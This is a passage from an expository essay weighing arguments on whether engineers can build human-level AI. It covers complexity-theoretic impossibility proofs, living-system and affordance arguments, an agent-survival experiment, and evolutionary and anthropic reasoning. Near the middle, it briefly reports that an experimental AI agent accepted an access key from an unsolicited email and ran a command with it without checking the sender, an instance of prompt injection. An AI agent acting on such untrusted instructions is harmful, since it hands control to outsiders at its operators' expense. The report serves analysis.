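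Their thought experiment gives an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, every advantage. Dr. Ingenia can collect examples of human behaviour at will, free of errors and bias, and can use any method, including methods that nobody has invented yet. Each example pairs a situation *s* with a behaviour *b*, both written as strings of 0s and 1s. The situations are up to *n* bits long. *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, and *B*ₛ is the set of behaviours that a human might show in situation *s*. The problem, which van Rooij and colleagues call AI-by-Learning, is to find a program of at most *K* bits for an algorithm *A* such that

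Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n)

The left side is the probability that the algorithm does something human-like in a randomly drawn situation. The fraction on the right is the probability of doing so by picking behaviours at random, and ε(n) is a small margin added to it. The margin can shrink as situations get longer, but no faster than 1/nᵈ for some fixed number *d*.

This standard is very low. Suppose each situation is 100 bits long and four of 1,024 possible behaviours are human-like in each. Blind guessing then succeeds 0.39% of the time. With a margin of 1/n², or 0.01%, an algorithm passes if it succeeds 0.40% of the time. Dr. Ingenia's method needs only a non-negligible chance, in the same sense, of producing such an algorithm.

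Van Rooij and colleagues prove that this problem is *intractable*. A problem is tractable if some algorithm solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size, such as n³. For n = 100, that is a million steps, which a computer doing a billion steps a second finishes in a thousandth of a second. An algorithm that needs 2ⁿ steps would take the same computer about 40 trillion years. Computer scientists usually prove a problem intractable by showing that a fast algorithm for it would also give a fast algorithm for a problem they already regard as intractable. Such proofs normally rest on the widely held assumption that P ≠ NP, or on a close relative of it. P ≠ NP means, roughly, that some problems are hard to solve even though a proposed solution is quick to check.

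The problem they start from is called Perfect-vs-Chance, and it has no particular connection with people. It supplies random strings of *n* bits, each with a label of 0 or 1, and a promise that one of these is true:

- Some efficient program of at most *k* bits gets every label right.
- No program of at most *k* bits, however slow, is right with a probability above 1/2 + 1/2^(n^(1−γ)), where γ is a constant between 0 and 1.

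The extra term in the second case shrinks so fast that this case hardly differs from tossing a coin. With n = 10,000 and γ = 1/2, the term is less than one in 10³⁰. The task is only to find out which case holds. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this is intractable, even though the cases are so far apart.

Now suppose that somebody had a fast method *M* for AI-by-Learning. They could use it on Perfect-vs-Chance as follows:

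1. Treat each string as a "situation" and its label as the "behaviour", and set K equal to k.
2. Run M on a sample, which yields a program of at most k bits.
3. Try the program on fresh strings and count how many labels it gets right.
4. Repeat this many times and keep the best program.
5. If the best program clearly beats coin-tossing, conclude that a perfect program exists. If not, conclude that none does.

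When a perfect program exists, each run of M has a fair chance of finding a program that does better than guessing, so repeated runs are very unlikely to all miss. When none exists, no program that M returns can do noticeably better than guessing. If M is fast, it would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly. This contradicts Hirahara's result, so no such M exists. Van Rooij and colleagues call this the Ingenia Theorem.

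"Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science" concludes that any AI system made in the next few decades is extremely unlikely to resemble a human mind and is at best a "decoy". The paper also argues that engineers could not build a mind quickly by making one ability at a time. If they could make and combine the pieces quickly, they would have a fast method for building the whole, which the paper's theorem rules out.

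Van Rooij and Guest restated the result in *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* (*Current Directions in Psychological Science*, 2026). They expect the sun to die before machine learning produces AGI. They argue that existing AI systems cannot realistically have the general abilities of humans, because engineers make these systems in hours, months or years, "not millennia or eons".

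### All distributions, or only ours?

The reduction uses no facts about human beings, and the computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy objects to it on that ground. In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), he accepts that the labels in Perfect-vs-Chance can come from any process that a computer can sample quickly. But he argues that a method for learning human behaviour only has to work on human behaviour. If someone gives it the strings from Perfect-vs-Chance, it may fail, and then there is no contradiction.

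The proof is valid if M has to work on every such distribution, and the appendix to the original paper does require this ("regardless of the distribution"). But then "AI-by-Learning" is the wrong name, because the problem is to find a method that can learn every tractable function from examples. Computer scientists have known roughly since Leslie Valiant's work in 1984 that no efficient method can do that.

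Human behaviour is far from arbitrary. Chess players' moves follow the rules of chess, and the photographs people look at contain surfaces and objects arranged in regular ways. A cryptographic hash function, by contrast, turns a message into a string that looks random, and its designers left no pattern for a learner to pick up. A distribution like that can be easy to sample but practically impossible to learn. Nobody has shown that human behaviour is this hard to learn.

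Guerzhoy also shows that the proof isn't specific to human behaviour. Every step stays the same if human behaviour is replaced with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted by what they show. The theorem would then imply that learning to classify those photographs is intractable, although a neural network learned to do it well in 2012. It would also imply that no machine can learn the trivial task of telling dark pictures from bright ones by their average brightness.

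The same feature appears in SAT, the problem of deciding whether all the logical conditions in a list can be true together. SAT is NP-hard in general, but a computer can solve it quickly if each condition involves only two variables. To show that a particular list is hard, someone has to examine that list.

Read correctly, the Ingenia Theorem means that every fast learner fails on *some* distribution. The conclusion about AI requires a much stronger claim, that every fast learner fails on the distribution of human behaviour. No theorem of this form could prove that, because van Rooij and colleagues grant that a suitable program exists. A method that ignores the data and immediately prints that program would be fast and would work on human behaviour. Nobody knows how to write such a method, but Dr. Ingenia may use any conceivable method. The hard part is finding the right one, and the theorem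 doesn't measure how hard that is.

Real learners fall somewhere between a blank slate and a machine with the answer already built in. Each has an inductive bias, meaning assumptions that make some patterns easier to learn than others. The convolutional network that did well on ImageNet, for example, detects the same small patterns anywhere in a picture, which suits photographs. Guerzhoy admits that researchers may never find the right bias for human-level AI, but he denies that anyone has proved they won't.

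He considers a possible repair to the argument. People can follow any recipe for a calculation, so human behaviour may include some unlearnable functions after all, such as encrypting messages. But people have small working memories and do long calculations on paper. Learning gets easier if the data include this written working. If the data leave out both the working and the secret key, a human observer couldn't learn to predict the result either, so a machine's failure to do so would hardly count against it.

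The closest van Rooij has come to answering the objection is a remark on social media, cited by Guerzhoy, that the theorem covers only distributions a computer can sample quickly. That is true, but countless such distributions have nothing to do with people, including some full of gibberish. The main text of the 2026 article repeats the original conclusion without discussing the objection.

Van Rooij and colleagues also maintain that today's AI systems fail even the low standard in their formula, which doesn't match what those systems do. A random string of 20 letters is almost never a sensible reply to a question, and chatbots give sensible replies all the time, so they beat chance by an enormous factor. Such systems may still be wrong in exponentially many situations, as Van Rooij and colleagues warn, but so would a very accurate system. There are about 10³⁰ situations of 100 bits, and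 a system that got 99% of them right would be wrong in about 10²⁸. A defender of the theorem can fairly reply that it concerns what happens as situations grow without limit, so success at present sizes doesn't refute it. But then the theorem doesn't show what engineers can achieve at the sizes people actually deal with.

*The Relativity of AGI* gives a different kind of impossibility proof, closer to Turing's. It shows that no computable procedure can correctly certify, for every possible system, whether it is an AGI. The result also applies to a system that tries to certify itself, which is a problem for any plan in which an AI repeatedly improves itself and relies on such a certificate at each step. But the proof doesn't rule out building an AGI, because engineers can build things they can't certify. They can also test a particular machine on a particular set of tasks, which is how people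 judge each other's abilities.

Guerzhoy has not proved the opposite of the theorem's main conclusion, and he does not claim to. He agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has shown that human-level AI is inevitable.

### What the theorem would imply about evolution

Van Rooij and colleagues describe building an AI as a search through a space of possibilities, and they allow any method of searching. Evolution was also a search with limited resources, so their argument should apply to it too. In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, Guerzhoy (2026) reasons that if P ≠ NP would make it intractable for any physical process to produce creatures with human-level language, then the existence of such creatures on Earth means that either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened here, perhaps something we notice only because we are its result. Guerzhoy would sooner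 doubt P ≠ NP, but a simpler explanation is that the problem was never intractable.

The contrast between years and "millennia or eons" matters little if the barrier is exponential. Suppose the work the search takes doubles with every extra bit in the situations a mind has to handle. Four billion years is a billion times longer than four years, and a billion is about 2³⁰, so the extra time adds only 30 bits. If engineers could reach 1,000 bits in four years, evolution would reach 1,030. A trillion trillion organisms searching in parallel would add about 80 more. Such a barrier would have stopped evolution at almost the same place as engineers, so the theorem can't support the process claim.

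Defenders of the theorem can reasonably reply that evolution never faced AI-by-Learning, because it had no examples of human behaviour to match. Humans became the standard only after evolution had produced them. Matching human behaviour could be intractable even if producing some intelligent creature was not.

But engineers can use the same reply, because they can reward what works, as selection did. The theorem concerns only machines that behave like people, and a machine that did people's work as well as they do, but in its own way, would be human-level by most of the performance definitions.

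Children are harder to explain away because they do have a target, which is to speak and behave like the people around them. They learn to do this within a few years, from a limited and untidy set of examples. So fast learning is possible for at least this large part of human behaviour, and it starts with a brain whose biases suit the task. The theorem doesn't settle whether engineers can find biases that work as well, or how much training can help to find them.

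## Does intelligence need a living body with goals of its own?

A child learning to talk has a body to keep alive, and wants food, warmth and company long before it can ask for them. Supporters of the living-system claim think such needs are essential to intelligence. They argue that only a system that maintains itself can have goals of its own, and that a system without such goals can't work out what is important in a new situation. Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), a computer scientist and two biologists, give the fullest version of the argument in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*.

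### The uses of a screwdriver

Their argument begins with *affordances*, the psychologist James Gibson's term for the opportunities and obstacles that surroundings present to a particular agent with a particular goal. A step lets one person climb but stops another who is in a wheelchair, so an affordance depends on both the object and the agent.

People find new affordances when they improvise. For example, someone might plug a dripping hole in the ceiling with a cork wrapped in a wax-soaked rag and hold it in place with duct tape. The repair relies on only a few properties of each object.

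A screwdriver is for turning screws, but it can also open a tin of paint, wedge a door open or scrape putty off a window. Roli and colleagues call the number of its uses "indefinite", meaning that nobody can list them all in advance, not that the number is infinite. The uses depend on what the user wants and can do, and on what else is nearby, all of which keep changing. For example, once the screwdriver is holding the door open, someone can carry a ladder through, which makes other things possible.

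You also can't deduce one use of an object from another. A car's engine block makes a good paperweight, its cylinders can hold wine bottles, and its corners can crack coconuts. You can't infer that its corners are sharp from the fact that it's heavy enough to hold down paper.

Roli and colleagues think this sets a limit on every algorithm. A program works with an ontology, a fixed stock of objects, properties and operations, and everything it does follows by rule from that stock. A planning program can work out that an engine block will open a coconut only if its programmer has supplied the facts that the block has hard, sharp corners, that hitting a breakable thing against such corners breaks it, and that coconuts are breakable. Roli and colleagues compare programs to Lego, where the combinations may be endless but the bricks are fixed, whereas a person with sticky tape and a knife can make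 new pieces.

They conclude that "algorithms cannot jury-rig", and that no algorithm can therefore have general intelligence, because it requires improvising. They extend this to robots and to neural networks, because designers choose the variables in a network's data and the function that its training optimizes.

### Where goals come from

Improvising also requires a goal, and Roli and colleagues hold that an algorithm can't want anything. The reason lies in self-maintenance, which biologists call *autopoiesis*. Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, explains it with a single cell:

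- The cell's metabolism makes proteins, fats and the building blocks of DNA.
- The proteins fold into working shapes only if the fluid inside the cell has the right composition.
- A membrane containing protein pumps keeps the composition right by controlling what enters and leaves.
- The membrane and pumps consist of fats and proteins that the metabolism made, and the enzymes that run the metabolism are proteins too.

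Each part of a cell depends on the others, and the cell has to keep rebuilding all of them. A candle flame also keeps itself going for a while, but it doesn't make its own parts.

A cell that stops maintaining itself dies, so food is good for it and poison is bad for it whether or not anyone is watching. A program has nothing comparable at stake, because people can store, delete and reload it without affecting how it performs. Jaeger argues that a program's goals always come from the people who wrote its instructions or chose its training objective.

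Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024) use this in *Naturalizing relevance realization* to explain how organisms decide what is relevant. They distinguish small worlds, such as chess, where every problem is well defined, from the large world that organisms live in, where clues are scarce and often misleading. What is relevant there depends on the organism. A single-celled paramecium has to drill through water as if through syrup, while a porpoise hardly notices the stickiness but has to deal with the way water flows.

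In a large world, an agent has to decide which features of a problem are relevant before it can start solving it. Rules of thumb don't solve this, because the agent first has to recognize which rule suits the situation. If it searches for the relevant features, it needs to know where to look, which is another search problem, and so on without end. Jaeger and colleagues infer that organisms must settle what is relevant by a process that no algorithm can capture completely. They think this process starts from the organism's most basic goal, to stay alive.

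The regress is a problem only if nothing stops it. A bacterium doesn't deliberate about which chemicals to examine, because evolution has already given it ways of telling certain foods from certain poisons. Evolution is an outer search that ran before the bacterium existed, and training is also an outer search. Training may not supply as good a starting point as evolution did, but the regress is no reason to think it can't.

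The philosopher Oisín Deery applies a similar idea to whole species in *Intelligence in humans, non-human animals, and machines*, a paper for the Cognitive Science Society. Deery argues that a species' survival needs are the proper measure of its intelligence and the main thing that shapes it. Engineers would have to give a machine some equivalent of this shaping. Deery says they cannot, but the reason given is much weaker than that claim: it is unclear how anyone would do it. Deery also limits the conclusion to what engineers can "currently" develop and to machines that are intelligent in the way evolved animals are, so a machine that reached the same abilities in a different way would not contradict it.

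### Searching without a list

The argument about screwdrivers has a gap, because a program doesn't need a list of uses if it can generate possible actions and test them. Thompson's tone detector is close to a counterexample. The program that ran his search contained no description of the chip's physics, yet it found a circuit that seems to have relied on stray electrical effects. The physical chip supplied properties missing from the program's ontology.

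The program exploited effects outside its ontology, which Roli and colleagues claim an algorithm can't do. They could correctly reply that the program never recognized those effects as useful and that Thompson chose its goal, but neither point shows that it didn't exploit them.

They do consider trial and error, using the example of a robot that has to open a coconut with only an engine block to help. Moving at random, the robot might bump into the block and register that it is hard and sharp. But how would it know that this matters and that pushing the block to the left doesn't? If the task takes several steps and only the last one is rewarded, the robot has no sign that it is getting closer, like someone who spins every wheel of Dawkins's combination lock again on each try.

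This difficulty makes the search slow but not impossible. The search is just as hard for a person who knows nothing about coconuts. People do better because they have a good idea of what will happen when a hard edge hits a brittle shell, so they can reject most actions without trying them.

Roboticists have been trying to give machines the same advantage. *World Models and Predictive Coding for Cognitive and Developmental Robotics* (2023) argues that robots need to learn affordances for themselves. It adds that the methods for this often overlap with those for learning a world model, which predicts how the robot's actions will change its surroundings. *Redefining Affordance via Computational Rationality* (2025) similarly treats perceived affordances as an agent's inferences from limited sensory input. The agent picks the action with the highest predicted usefulness and confidence. Neither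 approach needs a list of uses. A robot that can predict what a heavy, sharp-cornered object does to a brittle one can apply that prediction to coconuts, walnuts and blocks of ice.

Roli and colleagues would say that such a robot is still only combining pieces it was given, because its designers chose its sensors and the form of its data. But the human eye also has a fixed set of light-detecting cells, and people still discovered radio waves, which we can't see. Fixed inputs limit what a learner can sense directly, but they don't determine in advance what it can work out from them.

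The claim that algorithms only deduce has a similar weakness, because a program can follow its rules exactly and still produce a hypothesis that its data don't imply. Every step in a weather-forecasting program follows strictly from its rules, for example, but the forecast is still a guess about tomorrow and may be wrong.

Roli and colleagues extend their argument to mathematics, which seems the most rule-bound human activity. Andrew Wiles, who proved Fermat's Last Theorem, described his work as stumbling around in a dark room, bumping into furniture, until he found the light switch. They take this as evidence that mathematical insight is not algorithmic. But Wiles was describing how discovery feels, and an algorithmic search that sometimes succeeds could feel the same. Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, point out that programs have discovered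 new mathematical algorithms. One such program found faster ways to multiply matrices in 2022.

### Goals from someone else

Ma and Narayanan also reject the idea that goals have to come from within. They regard survival as one very difficult, long-running goal in a changing environment. It has produced intelligent animals because it is hard to achieve without intelligence, and they see no reason why a similarly difficult goal couldn't do the same for a machine. They require *grounding*, meaning that the machine's symbols have to correspond consistently to something outside them, but they think a digital environment that responds to the machine's actions can provide this.

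Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Jaeger defines general intelligence to include setting one's own goals, while Ma and Narayanan treat this as a human trait that an intelligent system could do without. Neither definition shows whether the source of a goal affects how well a system pursues it.

A plumber who mends somebody else's ceiling may not care about the ceiling at all. But once she accepts the job, the cork and the tape become relevant to her because she has a goal, wherever it came from.

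Jaeger's side has a good answer to this, which is that the plumber's instructions leave almost everything out. Nobody tells her not to flood the flat below or plug the leak with the customer's belongings. She knows what matters to her customers because she has needs like theirs, and a machine has none. Even so, a machine might learn what people care about from what they write and from their ratings of its answers, which AI companies already use in training. This second-hand knowledge may be too limited for unusual cases. We can find out by testing machines in those cases, but not from an account of what makes a cell alive.

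Human goals can also be far removed from survival. Pezzulo and Levin compare organisms by the size of the largest goal each can pursue. A bacterium responds to the concentration of sugar around it, while a person may work to stabilize world food prices over the next century, a period extending well beyond their own lifetime. Self-maintenance may explain how organisms came to have goals, but it doesn't explain how people can pursue goals like that one.

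Roli and colleagues also argue that AI systems don't act for themselves because a system's inputs fully determine its outputs, so nothing it does comes from "the historicity of internal organization". A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Thoughts on paper How Organisms Come to Know the World* replies that this is an obscure way of describing memory, which language models have in their trained weights and in the text they are currently processing. That is a fair reply to the point about inputs, since two networks with different training respond differently to the same question. It doesn't answer the point about self-maintenance, because a language model doesn't make and repair the structures that carry its history, as a cell does.

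### An attempt to make AI agents earn their living

In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) gave language models a reason to keep running. They set up six agents with long-term memory, software tools and internet access, but no task. Each call to the underlying model used up part of a budget, and an agent that ran out of money counted as dead.

The six agents began with a fixed balance of $600, and none earned enough to support itself before the money ran out, so the researchers started paying a basic income of $15 a day. In about twelve weeks, the agents' first independent earnings were $5, from a stranger who bought a book of essays that one of them had written and published. Masumori and colleagues report that a model that is competent at solving problems people give it is markedly weaker at finding and solving the problems it needs to solve to keep itself going.

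This is some evidence that directing oneself is a separate ability from solving problems. But the agents also faced obstacles that had little to do with intelligence. Many websites require a phone number or a test meant to exclude machines, and a capable person with no legal identity would also struggle to earn money online. The software had originally instructed the agents to have no independent goals. Their spontaneous activity rose steeply after the researchers removed this instruction, but other things changed around the same time, so Masumori and colleagues can't tell how much of the rise came from removing it. The models included Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and their makers have since released better ones.

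A budget is also a poor substitute for a metabolism, because the agents never made or repaired the computers they ran on. The experiment therefore tested whether they could earn money, not whether self-maintenance would have made them more intelligent. They failed to support themselves but could evidently still do a good deal of work, including writing essays, building a game and composing more than a thousand pieces of music.

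### The same computations in another material

A different reply accepts that staying alive places demands on a system but denies that only living matter can meet them. Page (2026), in *The Computational Primitives of Adaptation*, proposes six operations that any adaptive system has to perform, whatever it is made of:

- *Arouse*: set how much energy to use at the moment.
- *Orient*: select the inputs that matter most.
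- *Valence*: judge whether something is helpful or harmful.
- *Position*: locate itself and other things in space.
- *Boundary*: distinguish itself from its surroundings.
- *Attune*: adjust itself in response to what happens.

Page started with operations an amoeba can perform and kept those that passed four tests. A system must be unable to persist without the operation, the operation must appear in lineages that evolved separately, evolution must have preserved the machinery behind it, and it must not be a combination of other operations on the list. Escaping from danger failed the last test because it combines judging a threat, locating it, turning towards a way out and mobilizing energy.

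On this hypothesis, engineers should copy the computations but needn't copy the cells. Page suggests that several familiar faults in AI systems, including prompt injection, come from missing operations. In prompt injection, an outsider uses text to take control of what a system does. Something similar happened to one of the OpenLife agents, which accepted an access key from an unsolicited email and ran a command with it before checking who had sent the email.

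Page, the sole author, is affiliated with both a company and a university, and calls the theory a working hypothesis. Its evidence comes from living things. Even if every organism performs all six operations, a machine that performs them might not adapt as well. Page also says that machines would become adaptive only if they had to adapt to persist, so the theory still requires pressure to survive, though not living material.

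The theory is also about adaptation, not human-level intelligence. According to Page, an amoeba performs these six operations, but it lacks abilities such as playing chess. Chess programs beat every human player without regulating their energy or protecting themselves from harm. The six operations may well describe what a system needs to look after itself in a changing world, but they don't establish how much of human ability depends on doing so.

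### Lacking agency and lacking ability

The living-system literature often conflates the conclusion that machines lack the kind of agency organisms have with the conclusion that machines can't match human performance. Machines could lack that agency and still perform as well as humans.

The first claim is well supported for present machines, since no language model makes the parts it depends on. It is less clear whether the claim holds for every possible machine. *A Matter of Time* (López-Díaz and Gershenson, 2026) distinguishes four properties that people tend to treat as one. A system is autonomous if it regenerates the constraints that keep it going, and goal-directed if it tends to stay within the conditions it needs to survive. It has agency if it uses anticipation to change how it deals with its surroundings. It is open-ended if it can rebuild its own range of future possibilities,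 including what it measures and what counts as success.

López-Díaz and Gershenson agree with Jaeger that a thermostat gets its purpose from its users, while an organism's parts have a purpose because they help keep the organism going. But López-Díaz and Gershenson treat this difference as one sign among several, and deny that it is enough to separate every organism from every possible machine. They also object to theories that treat agency as a basic property of life without specifying the organization that produces it.

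The second conclusion also requires the premise that only this kind of agency can produce human-level performance. Roli and colleagues come close to abandoning this premise. They admit that observers may be unable to tell a sophisticated imitation of agency from real agency, and that their argument may then have no practical importance. They answer that their account still explains more about organisms than an algorithmic one does. That may be a good reason for biologists to prefer it, but it doesn't identify any task at which engineered machines will fail.

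Roli and colleagues also compare their result to Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that number theory can't prove every truth about numbers. Mathematicians kept using number theory because the exceptions rarely matter in practice. Scientists can likewise extend a model of an organism whenever it misses some behaviour, Roli and colleagues say, but will never finish. A machine with gaps that rare would easily count as human-level if we define human-level by performance, since people have gaps too.

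Jaeger makes firmer claims about performance. He concedes that algorithms outperform people at chess, complicated scheduling and very long proofs, but predicts that they can't compete on tasks that require common sense, a change of perspective, or making sense of ambiguous information. People can test these abilities, for example by giving a machine vague instructions and unfamiliar tools. If the machine did as well as a person, Jaeger's prediction would be false, but the machine would still not be an agent in his sense.

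Bakshi (2026), in *What General Intelligence Requires*, offers a useful test for the missing premise. Bakshi, a lawyer, proposes 23 constraints on general intelligence and accepts that humans are the only example available. To avoid mistaking human peculiarities for requirements, Bakshi keeps a constraint only if a system without the property would be unable to acquire skills in some significant range of fields. By this test, self-maintenance is a requirement only if a machine would be unable to learn such a range of skills because its own survival didn't depend on them. The most obvious skill it might fail to learn is looking after itself, which the OpenLife agents did badly. It is much less obvious that it would be unable to learn to mend ceilings or open coconuts.

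Even if human-level intelligence requires a living system, people might still be able to engineer one. Jaeger expects that AGI, if anyone ever creates it, will come out of a biological laboratory. Roli and colleagues suggest building robots from living cells, but they are wary of the idea because a machine that really chose its own goals might not share ours, and people might not be able to control it.

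## Does the fact that evolution produced intelligence show that engineers can?

Sceptics start from the fact that the only known human-level intelligence evolved, but some supporters of AI use the same fact to argue that engineers can build it. They reason that if a blind process could produce human intelligence, the problem can't be extremely hard, and that people, who can plan, should be able to solve it faster.

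### The comparison with flight

Hans Moravec, a roboticist then at Stanford, compared AI with heavier-than-air flight in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1976). Birds, bats and insects showed that such flight was possible long before people managed it, and within decades of the first aeroplanes people were flying far faster and farther than any animal. Moravec thought the main obstacle in both cases was power. An aircraft with a weak engine is very hard to build, but with enough power even a roof shingle will fly. He estimated that the computers of the time were about a million times too slow to match a human nervous system, and that engineers could close the gap in ten years.

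Moravec also argued that nothing in nature is impossibly hard to design. Suppose a device has 30 parts, each of which can take ten forms. There are 10³⁰ possible versions, far too many to try. But if a designer can perfect three parts at a time, there are ten groups with 1,000 versions each, so 10,000 trials are enough, plus some for fitting the groups together. Evolution couldn't try every combination either, and Moravec argued that it also worked in stages, from molecules to cells to organs. He concluded that if something exists in nature, engineers can be confident that designing an equally good one is feasible.

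Others doubted that a lack of computing power was the main problem. *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), a note in the computer files of the AI pioneer John McCarthy, warns that existing ideas in AI might not be enough even with a billion times the computing power.

Engineers built flying machines without having to breed them, which counts against one common form of scepticism. In Center on Long-Term Risk's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, an imaginary sceptic objects that evolution needed billions of generations to produce birds, so engineers might have to breed flying machines in the same way. The engineers' design is also tidier than evolution's. A bird's wing provides lift, thrust and control all at once, while a typical airliner has rigid wings for lift, engines for thrust and separate moving surfaces for control. Airliners lack some of birds'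 abilities, such as landing on a branch, but can carry hundreds of people across an ocean.

Flight is only one example, however, and intelligence may be different. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) bases the general argument on two premises. The first is that evolution produced human intelligence by mechanical, non-miraculous means. The second is that if evolution can do that, people can probably produce human-level AI before long, by which he means within centuries, unless something like a nuclear war or a decision to stop prevents it.

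Few scientists would dispute the first premise, so everything depends on the second. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, break it into smaller steps and call the result the argument from problem difficulty:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If evolution produced it, then producing it is not hard for evolution.
3. If it is not hard for evolution, then building a human-level machine is not extremely difficult for engineers.
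4. If it is not extremely difficult, engineers will probably do it before too long.
5. So engineers will build a human-level machine before long.

Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom accept step 1 and are willing to grant step 4. Most of their paper is about step 2, even though that step looks obvious.

### The view from a planet where evolution succeeded

In one kind of hypothetical universe, a smooth path of small improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to human-level brains, and most planets with life end up with intelligent species. In another kind, there is no such path, and evolution needs so much luck that it produces human-level intelligence on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life.

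In both universes, people who look back at their own history will find that evolution produced them. Planets where evolution didn't produce intelligence have nobody to report the failure. This is an *observation selection effect*, a bias in evidence that arises because only those who exist can observe it. Similarly, a reporter who interviews only lottery winners will learn nothing about the odds from the fact that they all won.

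Moravec's reasoning about stages overlooks this by assuming that evolution had only one planet's resources to work with. If evolution was running on an enormous number of planets, it could have produced a design on one of them that no sensible search would find, and that planet is where people would be discussing the question.

The problem doesn't affect every trait. Suppose we are undecided whether echolocation evolves on every planet like ours or on only 1% of them. Bats and dolphins echolocate, and humans could have existed without either, so finding echolocation here makes the first possibility 100 times as likely as the second. Humans could also have existed without flight, which evolved separately in insects, pterodactyls, birds and bats, according to Tublitz's *Flight Adaptations in Birds, Bats, and Insects*. We therefore have much better evidence that flight evolves easily than that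 human-level intelligence does, which is a serious weakness in Moravec's comparison.

### Ten rooms or a thousand

How much we can infer from our own existence depends on a disputed question in probability theory. Shulman and Bostrom introduce it with an example. God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand people in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. You know these rules, and you see that your room number is 10 or lower. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

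One answer uses the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), which tells you to reason as if you were a random member of the group of observers you belong to. Before you see your room number, heads and tails are equally likely. If the coin landed heads, you were certain to be in one of the first ten rooms. If it landed tails, the chance was only 10 in 1,000. So after seeing the number,

P(heads) = (½ × 1) / (½ × 1 + ½ × 1/100) = 100/101

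or about 99%.

The other answer adds the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), which treats your own existence as evidence that there are many observers. Tails creates 100 times as many people, so before you see your room number, you should think tails 100 times as likely as heads. Finding yourself in one of the first ten rooms then favours heads by a factor of 100. The two factors cancel, so you should give heads a probability of one half.

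Here, the two universes take the place of the coin. Under SSA, if the group consists of evolved intelligent beings, every member in either universe lives on a planet where evolution produced intelligence. What we see is certain under both theories, so our existence doesn't favour either of them.

Under SIA, our existence is almost enough by itself to show that intelligence evolves easily. The universe where it does has about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as many civilizations like ours, so it becomes 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as likely. Even biological evidence that favoured the lucky universe by a trillion trillion to one would hardly matter. But Shulman and Bostrom point out that humans appeared late in the Earth's history and see no sign of aliens, which would be odd if intelligence arose quickly almost everywhere. So SIA still allows evolution to need more than one solar system, on average, to produce intelligence,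 but it practically rules out odds like one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰.

It is hard to be comfortable with a strong conclusion about biology that relies on almost no biology. SIA has other implications that many people reject. It implies that if you think there is any chance that the universe contains infinitely many observers like you, you should be certain that it does. SSA is difficult to apply because its answers depend on who counts as a member of the group. If the group includes only people who know that they are in the first ten rooms, the room number gives you no evidence about the coin.

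Philosophers haven't settled the dispute between SIA and SSA, so an argument for AI that works only under SIA is weak. The argument is harder to make under SSA, because it needs evidence that we could have failed to find even though we exist.

### Octopuses, crows and elephants

Convergent evolution, in which separate lineages independently evolve a similar trait, provides such evidence. Our existence doesn't guarantee that intelligence evolved in any animal lineage other than our own.

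The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with a primitive nervous system, so octopuses evolved their large brains separately from ours. Moravec describes a film in which an octopus finds a lobster in a fishbowl sealed with a cork. The octopus probes the bowl, retreats to its den several times, then comes out and pulls the cork. Crows and ravens last shared an ancestor with humans about 300 million years ago. A crow named Betty, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. The elephant lineage split from ours about 100 million years ago. Moravec reports that elephants have stuffed their bells with mud before raiding a banana plantation at night.

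Shulman and Bostrom conclude that getting from a wormlike ancestor to complex learning, memory and tool use can't have been extraordinarily hard, because evolution did it several times. This rules out a set of ways human intelligence might have depended on luck.

The evidence from birds is stronger than it was in 2012. A mammal's neocortex, the outer part of the brain that handles reasoning and perception, has six neat layers. The corresponding parts of a bird's brain look like unstructured clumps of cells but contain similar circuits. Biologists disagreed for decades about whether birds and mammals inherited these circuits from their common ancestor, which lived about 320 million years ago, or evolved them separately.

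In February 2025 *Science* published three studies on this question. In one of them, *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues traced how sensory circuits form in chicks, geckos and mice. In all three animals, one set of neurons receives signals from the senses, a second combines them and a third sends the result elsewhere. The researchers injected chick embryos with a chemical that labels newly formed cells and tracked where those cells ended up. In one of the main bird circuits, the neurons that receive signals form first, whereas in mice other neurons form before them. The two circuits also grow from different regions of the embryonic brain. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues conclude that the circuits evolved separately and converged on a similar arrangement.

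*Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds* (Zaremba, Fallahshahroudi and colleagues, 2025) compares the brain cells of birds with those of mammals and reptiles. Birds share most types of inhibitory neuron, which quieten other neurons, with both groups, but many of their excitatory neurons, which pass signals on, have become quite different. "You can build the same circuits from different cell types," Bastienne Zaremba says in Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* (2025). This is another case of degeneracy, here between lineages instead of within one animal. It also somewhat weakens the structure claim, since planning and tool use evidently don't require a six-layered cortex. But bird brains also evolved, and they are no tidier than ours.

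The title of the Quanta article goes further than the experiments, which examined sensory circuits in chickens, not crows. The two lineages also did not start from nothing. The third study, *Enhancer-driven cell type comparison reveals similarities between the mammalian and bird pallium*, found that birds and mammals share much of the genetic control code for some types of brain cell, including inhibitory neurons.

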